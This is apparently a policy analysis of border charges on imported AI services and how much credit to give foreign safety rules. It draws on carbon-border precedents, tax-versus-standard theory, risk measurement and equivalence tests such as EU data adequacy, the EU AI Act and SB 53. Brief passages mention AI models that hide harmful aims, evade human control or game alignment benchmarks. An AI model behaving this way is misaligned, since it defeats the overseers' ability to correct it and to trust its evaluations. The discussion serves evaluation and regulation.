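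The importer would have to offer the same credit to its own developers. Otherwise a domestic developer that installed identical safeguards would still owe the full 200, so it would have no tax reason to install them. With the credit, it would also choose to remove 40 units and pay 160 in total. The credit would turn a compute tax into something close to a tax on the remaining risk, provided the importer could estimate how much risk the safeguards remove.

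An importer should not give the credit twice. If it charges only for the 60 remaining units and also refunds the 40 spent on compliance, the foreign developer owes 80 and pays 120 in total, including compliance, while its domestic rival also pays for safeguards but gets no refund.

A charge nominally on residual risk can also fail to reward safeguards if the importer uses an average instead of measuring each model. Keen and colleagues discuss border carbon charges based on the emissions of the importer's own industry. These charges are simpler to run but give foreign producers little or no reason to become cleaner. In the AI example, the importer would charge every foreign model for 60 units, the typical residual risk of a domestic one. The charge would fall from 200 to 120 for a foreign model with no safeguards and rise from 80 to 120 for one under the stricter standard. If domestic developers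 improved and the importer updated the average, the charge on imports would fall although the imports were no safer.

### Bans and pauses

Some safety rules forbid outright any model that exceeds a limit. Kaplow and Shavell (2002) point out in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* that a limit works like a tax that is zero up to the limit and prohibitive above it. A developer whose model stays below the limit has therefore paid nothing for the risk the model carries. If the importing country credited the prohibitive rate above the limit, it would waive its border charge on every permitted model from the country with the rule.

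Crediting the cost of a ban would be no better. Economists, including Kaplow and Shavell, count forgone profit as part of the cost of controlling a harm, so a developer that had expected to earn 1,000 from a forbidden model could claim 1,000 in compliance costs. That would cancel the charges on several other models without making any of them safer. A charge on residual risk avoids the problem. The forbidden model is never exported and incurs no charge, while a permitted model with 60 units of risk incurs a charge of 120. But the exporting country gets no reward at the border for preventing the most dangerous model, even though the ban also protects the importer.

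A pause is harder to value because it can raise or lower the total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides a growing supply of compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Risk builds up while an AI model is in use, and each advance to a stronger model adds more. The scenario's main figures, including a 75% probability of catastrophe if development runs at full speed, come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

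Gan first considers what happens if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at every level of capability. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because compute accumulates during the pause and the laboratory later passes more quickly through the stages where its models are most dangerous. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. Gan acknowledges that an early pause could also raise the risk if rapid catching up is itself dangerous.

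If the laboratory instead spends the pause on productive safety research, the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by between 21 and 68 percentage points across ten versions of Gan's assumptions about that research. These results come from a model built on judgements, but they show why an importer should not offer a fixed credit for each month of delay. Two pauses of equal length can have opposite effects, depending on when they start and what researchers do during them. It is safer to charge for the residual risk of the AI model that the developer eventually sells.

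### The case for no credit

There is a long-running debate in climate policy over whether standards should receive credit against border charges. Dominioni and Esty (2023) contrast the EU's position with that of the US government at the time, which wanted border charges to account for a wider set of policies that cut emissions.

Much of the case against giving credit is practical. The European Commission cites the difficulty of working out when a regulation is equivalent to a carbon price, and Boute finds that analysts generally agree. The comparison requires choosing a baseline, separating the effect of one rule from another, and deciding whether to count laws passed for other reasons, such as limits on local air pollution. Each choice could start a dispute. Clausing and Wolfram (2023), in *Carbon Border Adjustments, Climate Clubs, and Subsidy Races When Climate Policies Vary*, accept that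 a regulation can act as an implicit tax but say that the tax may be small or hard to measure. A country importing AI services would face these problems with less data, and developers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their home rules achieve.

Another argument is fairness to domestic developers. They pay for their own safeguards and get no refund, so a foreign developer has no obvious claim to one.

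Opponents of refusing credit for regulation argue that a border charge can duplicate a foreign rule just as it can duplicate a foreign tax. The Green Fiscal Policy Network argues that border charges should avoid double counting emissions that another country has already priced "or otherwise regulated", although it expects this to be difficult in practice. Refusing credit may also push governments towards taxes they are badly placed to run. A country with capable safety inspectors and a weak tax authority might get better results from a safety standard.

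The legal objection is that such a charge discriminates against countries that regulate differently. In *US–Shrimp*, a dispute over an American import ban meant to protect sea turtles, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a country may require foreign programmes to be comparable in effectiveness to its own but may not insist on essentially the same programme. Several trade lawyers whom Boute cites think that crediting only carbon prices comes close to insisting on the same programme. In an earlier case about gasoline, the WTO refused to accept administrative difficulty as an excuse when workable methods existed. Boute thinks the EU can meet this test for now, because no established method converts climate regulations into a carbon price. Both disputes concerned goods, and services fall under a separate agreement, so the rulings are only a guide to how an AI charge might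 fare.

For AI, whether it is reasonable to refuse a separate credit depends on the tax base. If the border charge is on residual risk, refusal is reasonable because the charge already reflects what the home standard achieved, and the foreign developer in the example pays 160, as its rival does. If the charge is on compute, refusal makes the safer developer pay 240 while one without safeguards pays 200. Practical difficulties would justify a cautious estimate of the risk removed, but refusing credit treats that reduction as zero, which is wrong for an effective standard.

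Many proposals fall between no credit and full credit. A VoxEU column on border carbon charges compares four designs, from no credit to credit for every kind of climate policy, and considers both of those unpromising. It favours choosing between the other two, which credit either explicit carbon prices or a broader measure of effective prices. Neither would help an AI importer much, because existing AI safety rules mostly do not work through prices.

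### When a standard is the better instrument

For rare and very large harms, a standard may be a better choice than a tax, although the example so far has treated standards as an imperfect substitute for taxes. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asks how a government should choose between the two when it doesn't know what compliance will cost. A tax fixes what producers pay for the last unit of harm but leaves the amount of harm uncertain, while a standard fixes the amount and leaves the cost uncertain.

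Weitzman's result, for a single producer, is a formula for the expected advantage of a price over a quantity:

advantage of a price = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

For AI safety, σ² measures the government's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit of safety. C″ is how quickly that cost rises as developers add more safety, and B″, which is negative, is how quickly the benefit of one more unit falls. Setting a price is better when the cost of one more unit changes faster than its benefit, and setting a quantity is better in the opposite case. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them would be inefficient, but it would be better than offering a price and hoping for enough planes.

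In the example so far, each unit of risk does the same harm by definition, so removing a unit always brings the same benefit and the tax is better. A real tax would need a measurable substitute for risk, such as a score on tests of dangerous capabilities. Danger might rise sharply past a certain score, for instance where a model becomes able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Suppose that each point above 60 does 10 of harm and each point below does 2. Suppose also that safeguards cost either *a*² ÷ 60 or *a*² ÷ 20, with equal probability, and that only the developer knows which.

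With a flat tax of 2, a developer with cheap safeguards removes 60 points. A developer with expensive safeguards removes only 20, so its model stays well inside the dangerous range. The next table shows the average cost of safeguards plus harm under each policy.

| Policy | Every point does 2 of harm | Points above 60 do 10 of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Flat tax of 2 | 160 | 240 |
| Flat tax of 4 | 183 | 183 |
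| Standard requiring a 40-point cut | 173 | 173 |
| Tax that rises with the harm | 160 | 170 |

When danger jumps at 60, the best flat tax is 4 per point. It keeps every model out of the dangerous range, but it also makes the developer with cheap safeguards spend heavily to remove all its risk. The standard does better, with an average of 173, which is Weitzman's case for quantities.

The last row shows Kaplow and Shavell's reply, which argues that Weitzman's result depends on limiting the government to a single tax rate. If the tax is 10 for each point above 60 and 2 for each point below, both developers leave the dangerous range, and the one with cheap safeguards goes further because the extra reduction is worth its cost. The average falls to 170. They add that uncertainty about the harm is not a reason to prefer the standard, since the government can set the tax equal to the harm it expects.

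For AI, Kaplow and Shavell's reply is sound in theory, but it requires the government to know roughly where the danger rises and to measure each model's position on a continuous scale. Weitzman observes that a pass-or-fail test can be much cheaper than continuous measurement, and gives the example of mines, where inspectors can check the pollution equipment more easily than the seepage. An AI regulator might similarly find it easier to check that a developer has secured a model against theft than to measure the remaining risk. Kaplow and Shavell also expect governments to correct a flat tax as they learn how companies respond, but that is less reassuring when the first serious mistake could be irreversible. Faivre and Cen add that a company may treat a tax as a fee and continue the taxed activity as long as it is profitable.

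Other conditions that favour taxes are also weak for AI. Weitzman finds that a tax has more of an advantage when many independent producers contribute to a harm, because those with low costs make most of the cuts. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they use similar methods. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, objects that Weitzman's formula assumes known probabilities for costs and damages, which nobody has for climate change. Nobody has them for AI catastrophes either, so the formula is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for calculating an answer.

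A standard also has to limit the risk itself to provide the certainty that Weitzman values. Gan distinguishes a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe from rules that fix how much compute goes to research. The ceiling limits the risk but lets the delay vary. In Gan's scenario, the delay is 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Rules on compute fix the dates but leave the risk uncertain, so an importer should not assume that a foreign rule caps risk just because it sets a firm limit on something.

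The choice of instrument changes the size of the credit but does not make a standard a payment. Under the rising tax, a model with no safeguards would owe 400 for the 40 points above the threshold and 120 for the 60 below it, or 520 in total. A foreign standard that removes the top 40 points cuts the charge to 120, an implicit credit of 400, or 77% of the gross charge. Under the flat tax of 2, the credit for the same standard was 80, or 40%. An importer that believes danger rises sharply should therefore give much more credit than a flat tax would to standards that keep models out of the worst range. It should still collect the remaining 120, because its own developers pay for the same residual risk.

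An importer might also decide that no charge could make a model above the threshold acceptable. It could then apply its own standard to foreign models, which would amount to banning those that fail, as Keen and colleagues observe of carbon-intensive goods. The border charge and any credit would apply only to the models that pass.

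## Can the cost or effect of a safety rule be measured?

To credit a foreign safety rule, an importing country has to know what the rule costs developers or how much risk it removes. Governments and economists have spent more than fifteen years on the same two questions in climate policy. Their task is easier than that of AI regulators because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, and engineers know how to count it. Even so, the high end of a careful estimate of what one country pays to avoid a tonne can be more than twice the low end.

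### Putting a price on climate rules

The broadest early attempt was the Productivity Commission's *Carbon Emission Policies in Key Economies* (2011). The Australian government asked the commission, its economic advisory body, to estimate "effective" carbon prices in Australia and eight other economies, including China, Germany and the United States. According to a commission methodology paper, these prices included both explicit prices, such as carbon taxes, and the implicit prices created by technology rules, renewable energy targets and subsidies. The commission had six months, which its chairman, Gary Banks, called challenging in *Comparing carbon policies internationally*.

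The commission's staff found more than 1,000 policies and analysed the major ones in electricity generation and road transport. For each policy they estimated the subsidy equivalent, roughly the extra money it channels to cleaner production. They then estimated how many tonnes of emissions it avoided, compared with what would have happened without it. Dividing one by the other gives a cost per tonne:

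implicit abatement subsidy = subsidy equivalent ÷ tonnes avoided

The main difficulty in calculating a climate policy's cost per tonne is estimating the emissions it avoids. Suppose a government pays households 300 dollars above the market price for each megawatt-hour of solar power. If that power replaces coal, which emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the policy costs 300 dollars a tonne. If it replaces gas, which emits about half as much, the policy costs 600 dollars a tonne. Nobody can observe which power station would have run without the solar power, so the analyst has to model it.

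The commission's estimate for Australia's main electricity programmes averaged between 44 and 99 Australian dollars a tonne, according to a blog post, *Are current carbon policies cost-effective?* (2011). Germany had devoted the largest share of its national income to cutting emissions from electricity and had also cut them the most. But the commission would not turn these results into one price per country because, according to its key points, published as *Emission reduction policies and carbon prices in key economies*, such different measures "cannot be expressed as an equivalent single price". An average would have hidden how widely costs varied between programmes in the same country, and that support for biofuels and small-scale renewables had achieved little at a high price. The cost per tonne was also a poor guide to what exporters paid, because the policies had raised electricity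 prices only modestly outside Germany and Britain.

Later work has narrowed the question but has not settled it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, built on the Australian study and found that explicit and implicit carbon prices varied considerably within and between countries. In 2023 the Productivity Commission published new figures for Australia, again measure by measure, according to the Australian Energy Council's *Carbon emissions* (2023).

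The OECD's regular series on effective carbon rates does not estimate a counterfactual. It adds up carbon taxes, the price of emissions permits and fuel taxes, all per tonne of carbon dioxide. A litre of petrol produces about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a fuel tax of 50 euro cents a litre comes to about 217 euros a tonne. The 2023 edition covered 72 countries with about 80% of the world's emissions and found that more than 40% of those countries' emissions carried some price. The method is precise because it leaves out policies with no tax rate to add up, such as rules that close coal plants or limit a factory's emissions, which are the ones an importer would find hardest to credit.

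The OECD's Inclusive Forum on Carbon Mitigation Approaches, which began work in 2023, takes the opposite approach. Its members compile inventories of climate policies and use models to estimate how many tonnes of emissions each policy or package avoids. The estimates can cover regulations, but they raise the modelling problem again, and overlapping policies make it worse. If a country has both a renewable energy target and a carbon tax, the tonnes credited to the target depend on whether the analyst counts the tax first. The forum helps governments compare their policies but does not certify that one country's policies are equal to another's.

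Dominioni and Esty are among the scholars who want border charges to credit more than explicit carbon prices, by converting other policies into an equivalent price. The OECD's arithmetic is enough to convert fuel taxes, but converting regulations would require estimating the same counterfactuals that stopped the Productivity Commission. The proposal could also burden the countries least able to make these calculations, because a credit for regulation would require far more evidence than a tax receipt. Magnaghi, in *The CBAM Regulation and US BCA proposals*, already lists the ordinary credit for carbon prices among four features of border charges most likely to impose excessive administrative costs on developing countries.

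### Charging for emissions instead

American legislators have mostly avoided having to price foreign regulations. Their bills would instead charge for the pollution from making a product.

Burton, Windorf and Ye (2026), in *Developments in Border Carbon Adjustments in the 119th Congress and Abroad*, describe the Foreign Pollution Fee Act, which two Republican senators introduced in April 2025. It would compare the emissions from making a product abroad with those from making it in the United States. The charge on an imported product with 20% to 200% more emissions would be 25% to 80% of its customs value. The bill explicitly creates no carbon price for American producers. The Clean Competition Act, a Democratic bill from the previous Congress, would charge both domestic and foreign producers $55 for each tonne of emissions above a benchmark, which starts at the American industry average.

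A shipment worth 1,000 dollars might emit 1.5 tonnes if made abroad, 50% more than the 1 tonne it would emit if made in the United States. If the Republican bill's rate rises in a straight line across that range, the fee is about 34%, or 340 dollars. The Democratic bill would charge 55 dollars a tonne on the extra half-tonne, or 27.50 dollars. If a foreign regulation made the factory as clean as an American one, both charges would fall to zero, at least until the Democratic bill's benchmark tightened.

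The size of the first charge shows how poorly such a fee can match the harm. Sandler, Jiang and Schrag estimate in *The Revenue Potential and Country Exposure of a U.S. Border Carbon Adjustment* that the Republican bill could raise up to 198 billion dollars over five years, equivalent to a carbon price of about 1,200 dollars a tonne. Their figures are upper bounds because they ignore changes in trade. Canada would owe the most, about 11 billion dollars a year. Under the Democratic bill, Canada is not among the 20 countries that would owe the most, and Sandler and colleagues note that it could avoid most of such a charge if it could deduct its own carbon price.

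By default, the Republican bill would use a country's average emissions for each product, which weakens the reward for cleaner production. Individual factories could use their own figures only under strict conditions, including real-time monitoring, American access to the data and no government ownership. Where the foreign data are less detailed than the American data, the bill would add 20% to the foreign figure. A country importing AI services could use a similar surcharge to encourage disclosure, but it would first need an estimate of the foreign model's risk. An AI version of these bills would charge for the difference between that risk and a domestic benchmark, which is the same as the residual-risk charge.

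The United States has had little success in getting its own regulations counted in Europe. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU took note of American concerns about smaller businesses and promised more flexibility in applying CBAM. It had already agreed to exempt companies that import less than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year. Burton and colleagues explain that this exempts 90% of importers but keeps 99% of the emissions in the scheme. The exemption saves small importers paperwork wherever their goods come from, but it gives no country credit for its regulations. The EU's final crediting rules still count only explicit carbon prices.

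### What safety rules cost AI developers

There are few usable official figures on the cost of complying with safety rules for the most advanced AI models, even though costs should be easier to measure than effects because companies keep accounts. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act estimated that a supplier would spend 6,000 to 7,000 euros on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros on verification, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. These figures are for products such as software for screening job applicants. The assessment doesn't cover the duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because legislators added them during later negotiations. Scaling the figures up wouldn't work either, because the cost of testing a model for dangerous capabilities has little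 to do with the cost of documenting recruitment software.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the largest developers directly. Fiscal analyses of bills in those states mainly cover costs to the government, such as staff to receive reports. An importer could not use them to find out what a developer spends on safety frameworks, incident reports or legal advice.

A developer's own accounts would not show how much the law costs either, because that depends on what the importer counts as a cost. Suppose a company spends 30 million dollars a year on tests, security and safety reports, and would have spent 24 million without any law. Suppose the law also delays a release by two weeks, at 50 million a week in lost profit. The law has cost the company 6 million dollars if the importer counts only the extra spending, 30 million if it counts everything the law requires, and 130 million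 if it adds the delay. All three figures are defensible, and the largest is more than twenty times the smallest.

The gap between legally required and voluntary safety work is large in practice. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes long risk reports under its own responsible scaling policy and has a separate "frontier compliance framework". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin's description is right, an importer that credited all of Anthropic's safety spending would credit the exporting country for work its law does not require.

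That might be harmless under a charge on residual risk, where the importer does not need to know why a developer is careful. It matters for a credit meant to reward governments, especially if the developer can drop the voluntary part when money is tight.

### How much risk the rules remove

The latest evidence on whether outsiders can measure the risk of an advanced model comes from reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report argues that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models is low. One supporting claim is that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations, meaning a model that pursues harmful aims its developer has not noticed, is "very unlikely". Another is that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe.

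A tax must be calculated from numbers, and such words can stand for a wide range of them. American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for probabilities from 5% to 20% and "likely" for 55% to 80%. On that scale, if a model is very unlikely to have such a flaw and the safeguards are likely to work, the chance that the flaw exists and the safeguards fail is between 1% (5% × 20%) and 9% (20% × 45%). Anthropic may have much smaller probabilities in mind. An importer's border charge would be nine times as large under the high reading as under the low one.

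Independent reviewers have not quantified the risk either. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

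Their reason for agreeing is a problem for a credit. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A safety rule should not be credited with preventing harm that a model is unable to do. If a model would carry only 5 units of risk with no precautions, a rule that removes 1 of them should earn credit for only that 1. The same precautions might remove 40 units from a more capable model, or none, so an importer would have to repeat the estimate for every generation of models.

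Giving reviewers more access has not settled how to interpret the evidence. METR used extensive private data from Anthropic to examine a different part of the same report, on the danger that AI speeds up AI research beyond human control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had revised since its previous report. A companion paper, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.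 An importing government might see the full evidence under a confidentiality agreement, but it would then struggle to defend its charge in public or before a trade tribunal.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to a blog post on the August document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and revised its past rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. An importer that had given a credit for those filters would have paid for eleven months of protection that was partly missing. It could reclaim the credit afterwards if the developer found the gap and reported it.

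Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science is ready. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model that scores well on an alignment benchmark has merely been trained to game the test. Cotra adds that companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could check, so better auditors would not solve the problem.

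Misuse is easier to model than loss of control. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, built nine models of cyberattacks. Each one divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models simulating experts derive these estimates from an AI model's scores on hacking tests. Repeated random draws from the estimates give a range for the total harm.

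The same structure could put a value on a safeguard. Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 4 attempts a year, and a successful attack does 2 million dollars of damage. If a safeguard cuts their success rate from 10% to 6%, it prevents 8 attacks and 16 million dollars of harm:

harm prevented = groups × attempts × fall in success rate × damage per attack

If each of these four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product would typically be wrong by a factor of four (2 to the power √4). The safeguard would then be worth between 4 and 64 million dollars. Researchers can use records of past cybercrime to correct their estimates, but there are no past cases of an AI catastrophe, so a model such as Gan's, described earlier, has to start from forecasters' judgements.

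### Why an index of institutions is no substitute

An importer might look at a country's institutions instead of trying to measure risk. The most detailed recent survey is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Chinese researchers wrote most of it, a Cambridge academic co-led the project, and contributors included Alibaba, Huawei and several Western research groups.

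The survey covers 24 countries, 13 of them high-income. Researchers used public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether the law requires developers to report AI incidents. They used the answers to rate each country on 22 indicators, each with five tiers from S (highest) to D (lowest). A rating in the top two tiers means the country has "relatively stable arrangements". The table gives the results for the survey's six dimensions.

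| Dimension | Share of assessments in the top two tiers | Weakest indicator, with countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and implementation: 7 of 24 |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | System registration and auditing: 6 of 24 |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border information sharing and exercises: 7 of 24 |
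| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident and near-miss reporting: 6 of 24 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Risk mitigation and deployment controls: 5 of 24 |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models: 5 of 24 |

Countries do best at setting up institutions and worse at the activities most likely to reduce risk directly. Two-thirds have stable arrangements for writing and updating AI standards, but only about a fifth have them for controlling how companies deploy AI. For an importer, this suggests that a foreign AI law is weak evidence that the country controls AI in practice.

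But the tiers do not measure how much risk a country has removed. A country can reach the second-highest tier for safety testing if its institutions have published adversarial tests of specific models and evaluations of whole systems, even if the tests show that the safeguards fail. For deployment controls, it needs only a filing requirement, a legal power to suspend systems and one use of that power since 2024. On the laws indicator, a privacy regulator's decision against a chatbot counts as regulatory action, although it may do nothing about catastrophic risk.

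The survey also depends on what governments publish. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a secretive country with strict inspectors could do worse than an open one with lax inspectors. The World Internet Conference publishes no overall score or ranking of countries and warns readers not to treat the survey as one.

Even with perfect information, tiers would be unsuitable for setting a credit because they rank countries without measuring how far apart they are. Moving from B to A might halve the risk from a country's models or leave it unchanged, so an importer that gave 20% more credit for each tier would be choosing that figure arbitrarily. Similarly, an index that counted climate policies would have given full points to the biofuel and small-scale renewable schemes that, according to the Productivity Commission, avoided few emissions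 at a high cost. Tiers also describe whole countries, while a border charge applies to one developer's model, and that developer may be careless even if its country's regulator is good.

### Using the three yardsticks now

An importer could apply compliance cost today, unlike the other two yardsticks from the previous section. It would have to define in law which costs count, for instance by excluding lost profits and work the developer would have done anyway. Auditors might then agree on a figure to within a factor of two, although deciding what the developer would have done anyway will always require judgement. But cost is the wrong thing to measure, even if it can be measured fairly accurately, as the example of the wasteful standard showed.

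The importer cannot calculate a safety rule's shadow price, which is the cost of the last safeguard divided by the amount of risk that safeguard removed. If the cost could be wrong by a factor of two and the risk by a factor of four, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of nearly five. Rules that only require a company to publish its plans or report incidents may have no last unit of risk reduction to price.

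The right thing to measure is residual risk, the risk that remains after a safety rule is applied. An importer could try to measure it only for narrow dangers such as cyberattacks, where estimates could plausibly be off by a factor of four. For loss of control of an AI system, the importer would have only expert opinions that the risk is "low", and no agreed way to convert them into a monetary value.

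In the earlier example, the gross charge on a model was 200 million dollars, and a standard that removed 40 of 100 units of risk earned a credit of 80 million. With a fourfold error in either direction, the credit could be as low as 20 million or as high as 320 million, and the higher figure exceeds the whole charge. On the same evidence, a cautious importer would credit 20 million and require the developer to justify any more, while an importer that used the most generous estimate would waive the entire charge.

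## How would an importer decide that a foreign regime is equivalent?

An importer can judge whether a foreign safety rule works even if it cannot measure how much risk the rule removes. Governments already make such judgements about other countries' privacy laws, stock exchanges, aviation regulators and corporate taxes. In an equivalence determination, the importer decides whether to recognise a foreign regime, for which models and dangers, and for how long. The determination does not produce a number, so it cannot set the size of a credit by itself.

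The importer would first state the outcome it wants. It would then compare its own law with the foreign one, check how well the foreign regulator enforces it, and decide between full and partial recognition. After that, it would watch for changes and withdraw recognition if the regime weakened. No country seems to have done this for AI, but each step has a precedent in another field.

### Stating the outcome

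Companies may freely send personal data from the EU to another country if the European Commission has found that the country protects the data adequately. The Commission once made such a finding for American companies that joined a scheme called Safe Harbour, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled it invalid on 6 October 2015, in a case that began with a complaint by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. According to the law blog Lawrope, "adequate" protection had to be essentially equivalent to the EU's own. A foreign country may use different legal methods, but they have to work in practice.

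The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2016, which added an American ombudsperson to handle complaints about surveillance. The court announced on 16 July 2020, in *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), that it had struck down Privacy Shield too. The judges found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that the ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence agencies.

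A third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, has done better so far. The EU's General Court upheld it on 3 September 2025, and the French politician Philippe Latombe appealed on 31 October, according to JD Supra's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. Baker McKenzie's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework still business as usual* notes that the court did not require the United States to have identical security standards. But Lawfare suggests that the result may owe more to the challenger's weak arguments than to the framework's strength.

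An AI importer should define the outcome it requires precisely enough for a court to check. After the Commission approved Safe Harbour, and again after it approved Privacy Shield, judges compared the protections the EU promised its citizens with those they would get in America. "Comparable AI safety" would be too vague for such a comparison. An importer could instead require that no developer release a model, or use it extensively inside the company, until an independent reviewer has assessed its potential for mass-casualty harm and a regulator has the power to stop the release or use. A foreign country could meet that requirement through licences, inspections or a state testing laboratory.

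### The likely benchmark

To compare legal texts, the importer needs a benchmark, and only a few laws deal directly with the most dangerous models. The most demanding is probably the EU AI Act. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer of such a model must test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

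A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises its steps. A company that signs the code writes a safety framework and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. For each model, it identifies the systemic risks, builds scenarios, runs state-of-the-art tests and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also gives independent evaluators free access to the model. If the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show compliance in some other way.

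The closest American equivalent is California's SB 53, which Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* calls the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack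 or serious crime unsupervised, or evades control.

SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework contains. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that promised little could therefore comply easily. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature had passed it. That version required reasonable safeguards and told companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York later amended the act to follow California's approach more closely.

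An importer that compared these laws line by line would find that neither meets all of the other's requirements. The EU code gives a company 10 days to report an incident that caused a death, while SB 53 allows 15. But SB 53 requires a warning within 24 hours of discovering that an incident puts lives in imminent danger, as well as regular reports on the dangers of models used inside the company. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under SB 53. The importer would have to judge whether each difference affects the outcome it has stated. A five-day delay in a report probably would not, but leaving out a whole class of dangerous models would.

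### A recognition clause already in SB 53

SB 53 contains a small equivalence procedure. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on incident reporting are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The document must also aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare to the office that it will follow the federal rules, and California treats compliance with them as compliance with its own.

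The clause covers only incident reporting. Californian developers would still have to publish their frameworks, and foreign law does not qualify however strict it is. But two features of the clause would be useful at a border. First, a developer that has chosen the federal route and breaks the federal rules also violates California's law, so California can punish the breach even if the federal government does not. An importer could copy this by giving a foreign developer credit for following its home rules and cancelling the credit if the developer breaks them. Second, the office must revoke a designation once the federal rules no longer meet the conditions, so it cannot keep a weakened regime on the list as a favour.

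### The equivalence checklist

An importer can turn its desired outcome into an equivalence checklist of five tests:

1. The regime binds developers by law.
2. It covers both exported models and models used only inside the company.
3. It addresses severe risks.
4. Somebody independent of the developer checks compliance.
5. The government enforces the rules.

A regime has to be legally binding because a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. California's legislators gave a related reason for SB 53, saying that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

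The coverage test deals with two gaps. A country could exempt exports, in which case its rules would do nothing for the importer's residents. It could also ignore models that a company never sells, which the border charge misses too. Because the charge concerns only the exported model, a developer could fairly object to losing the whole credit over the second gap. The objection to a reduced credit is weaker, because the company may use an internal model to build the exported one, and a failure inside the company can harm people in other countries.

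Without the test on severe risks, an importer might credit rules against other harms. Laws on labelling AI-generated images or on discrimination in hiring can be strict and well enforced without reducing the danger of a pandemic or a loss of control. The importer should apply this test separately to each danger its own tax covers.

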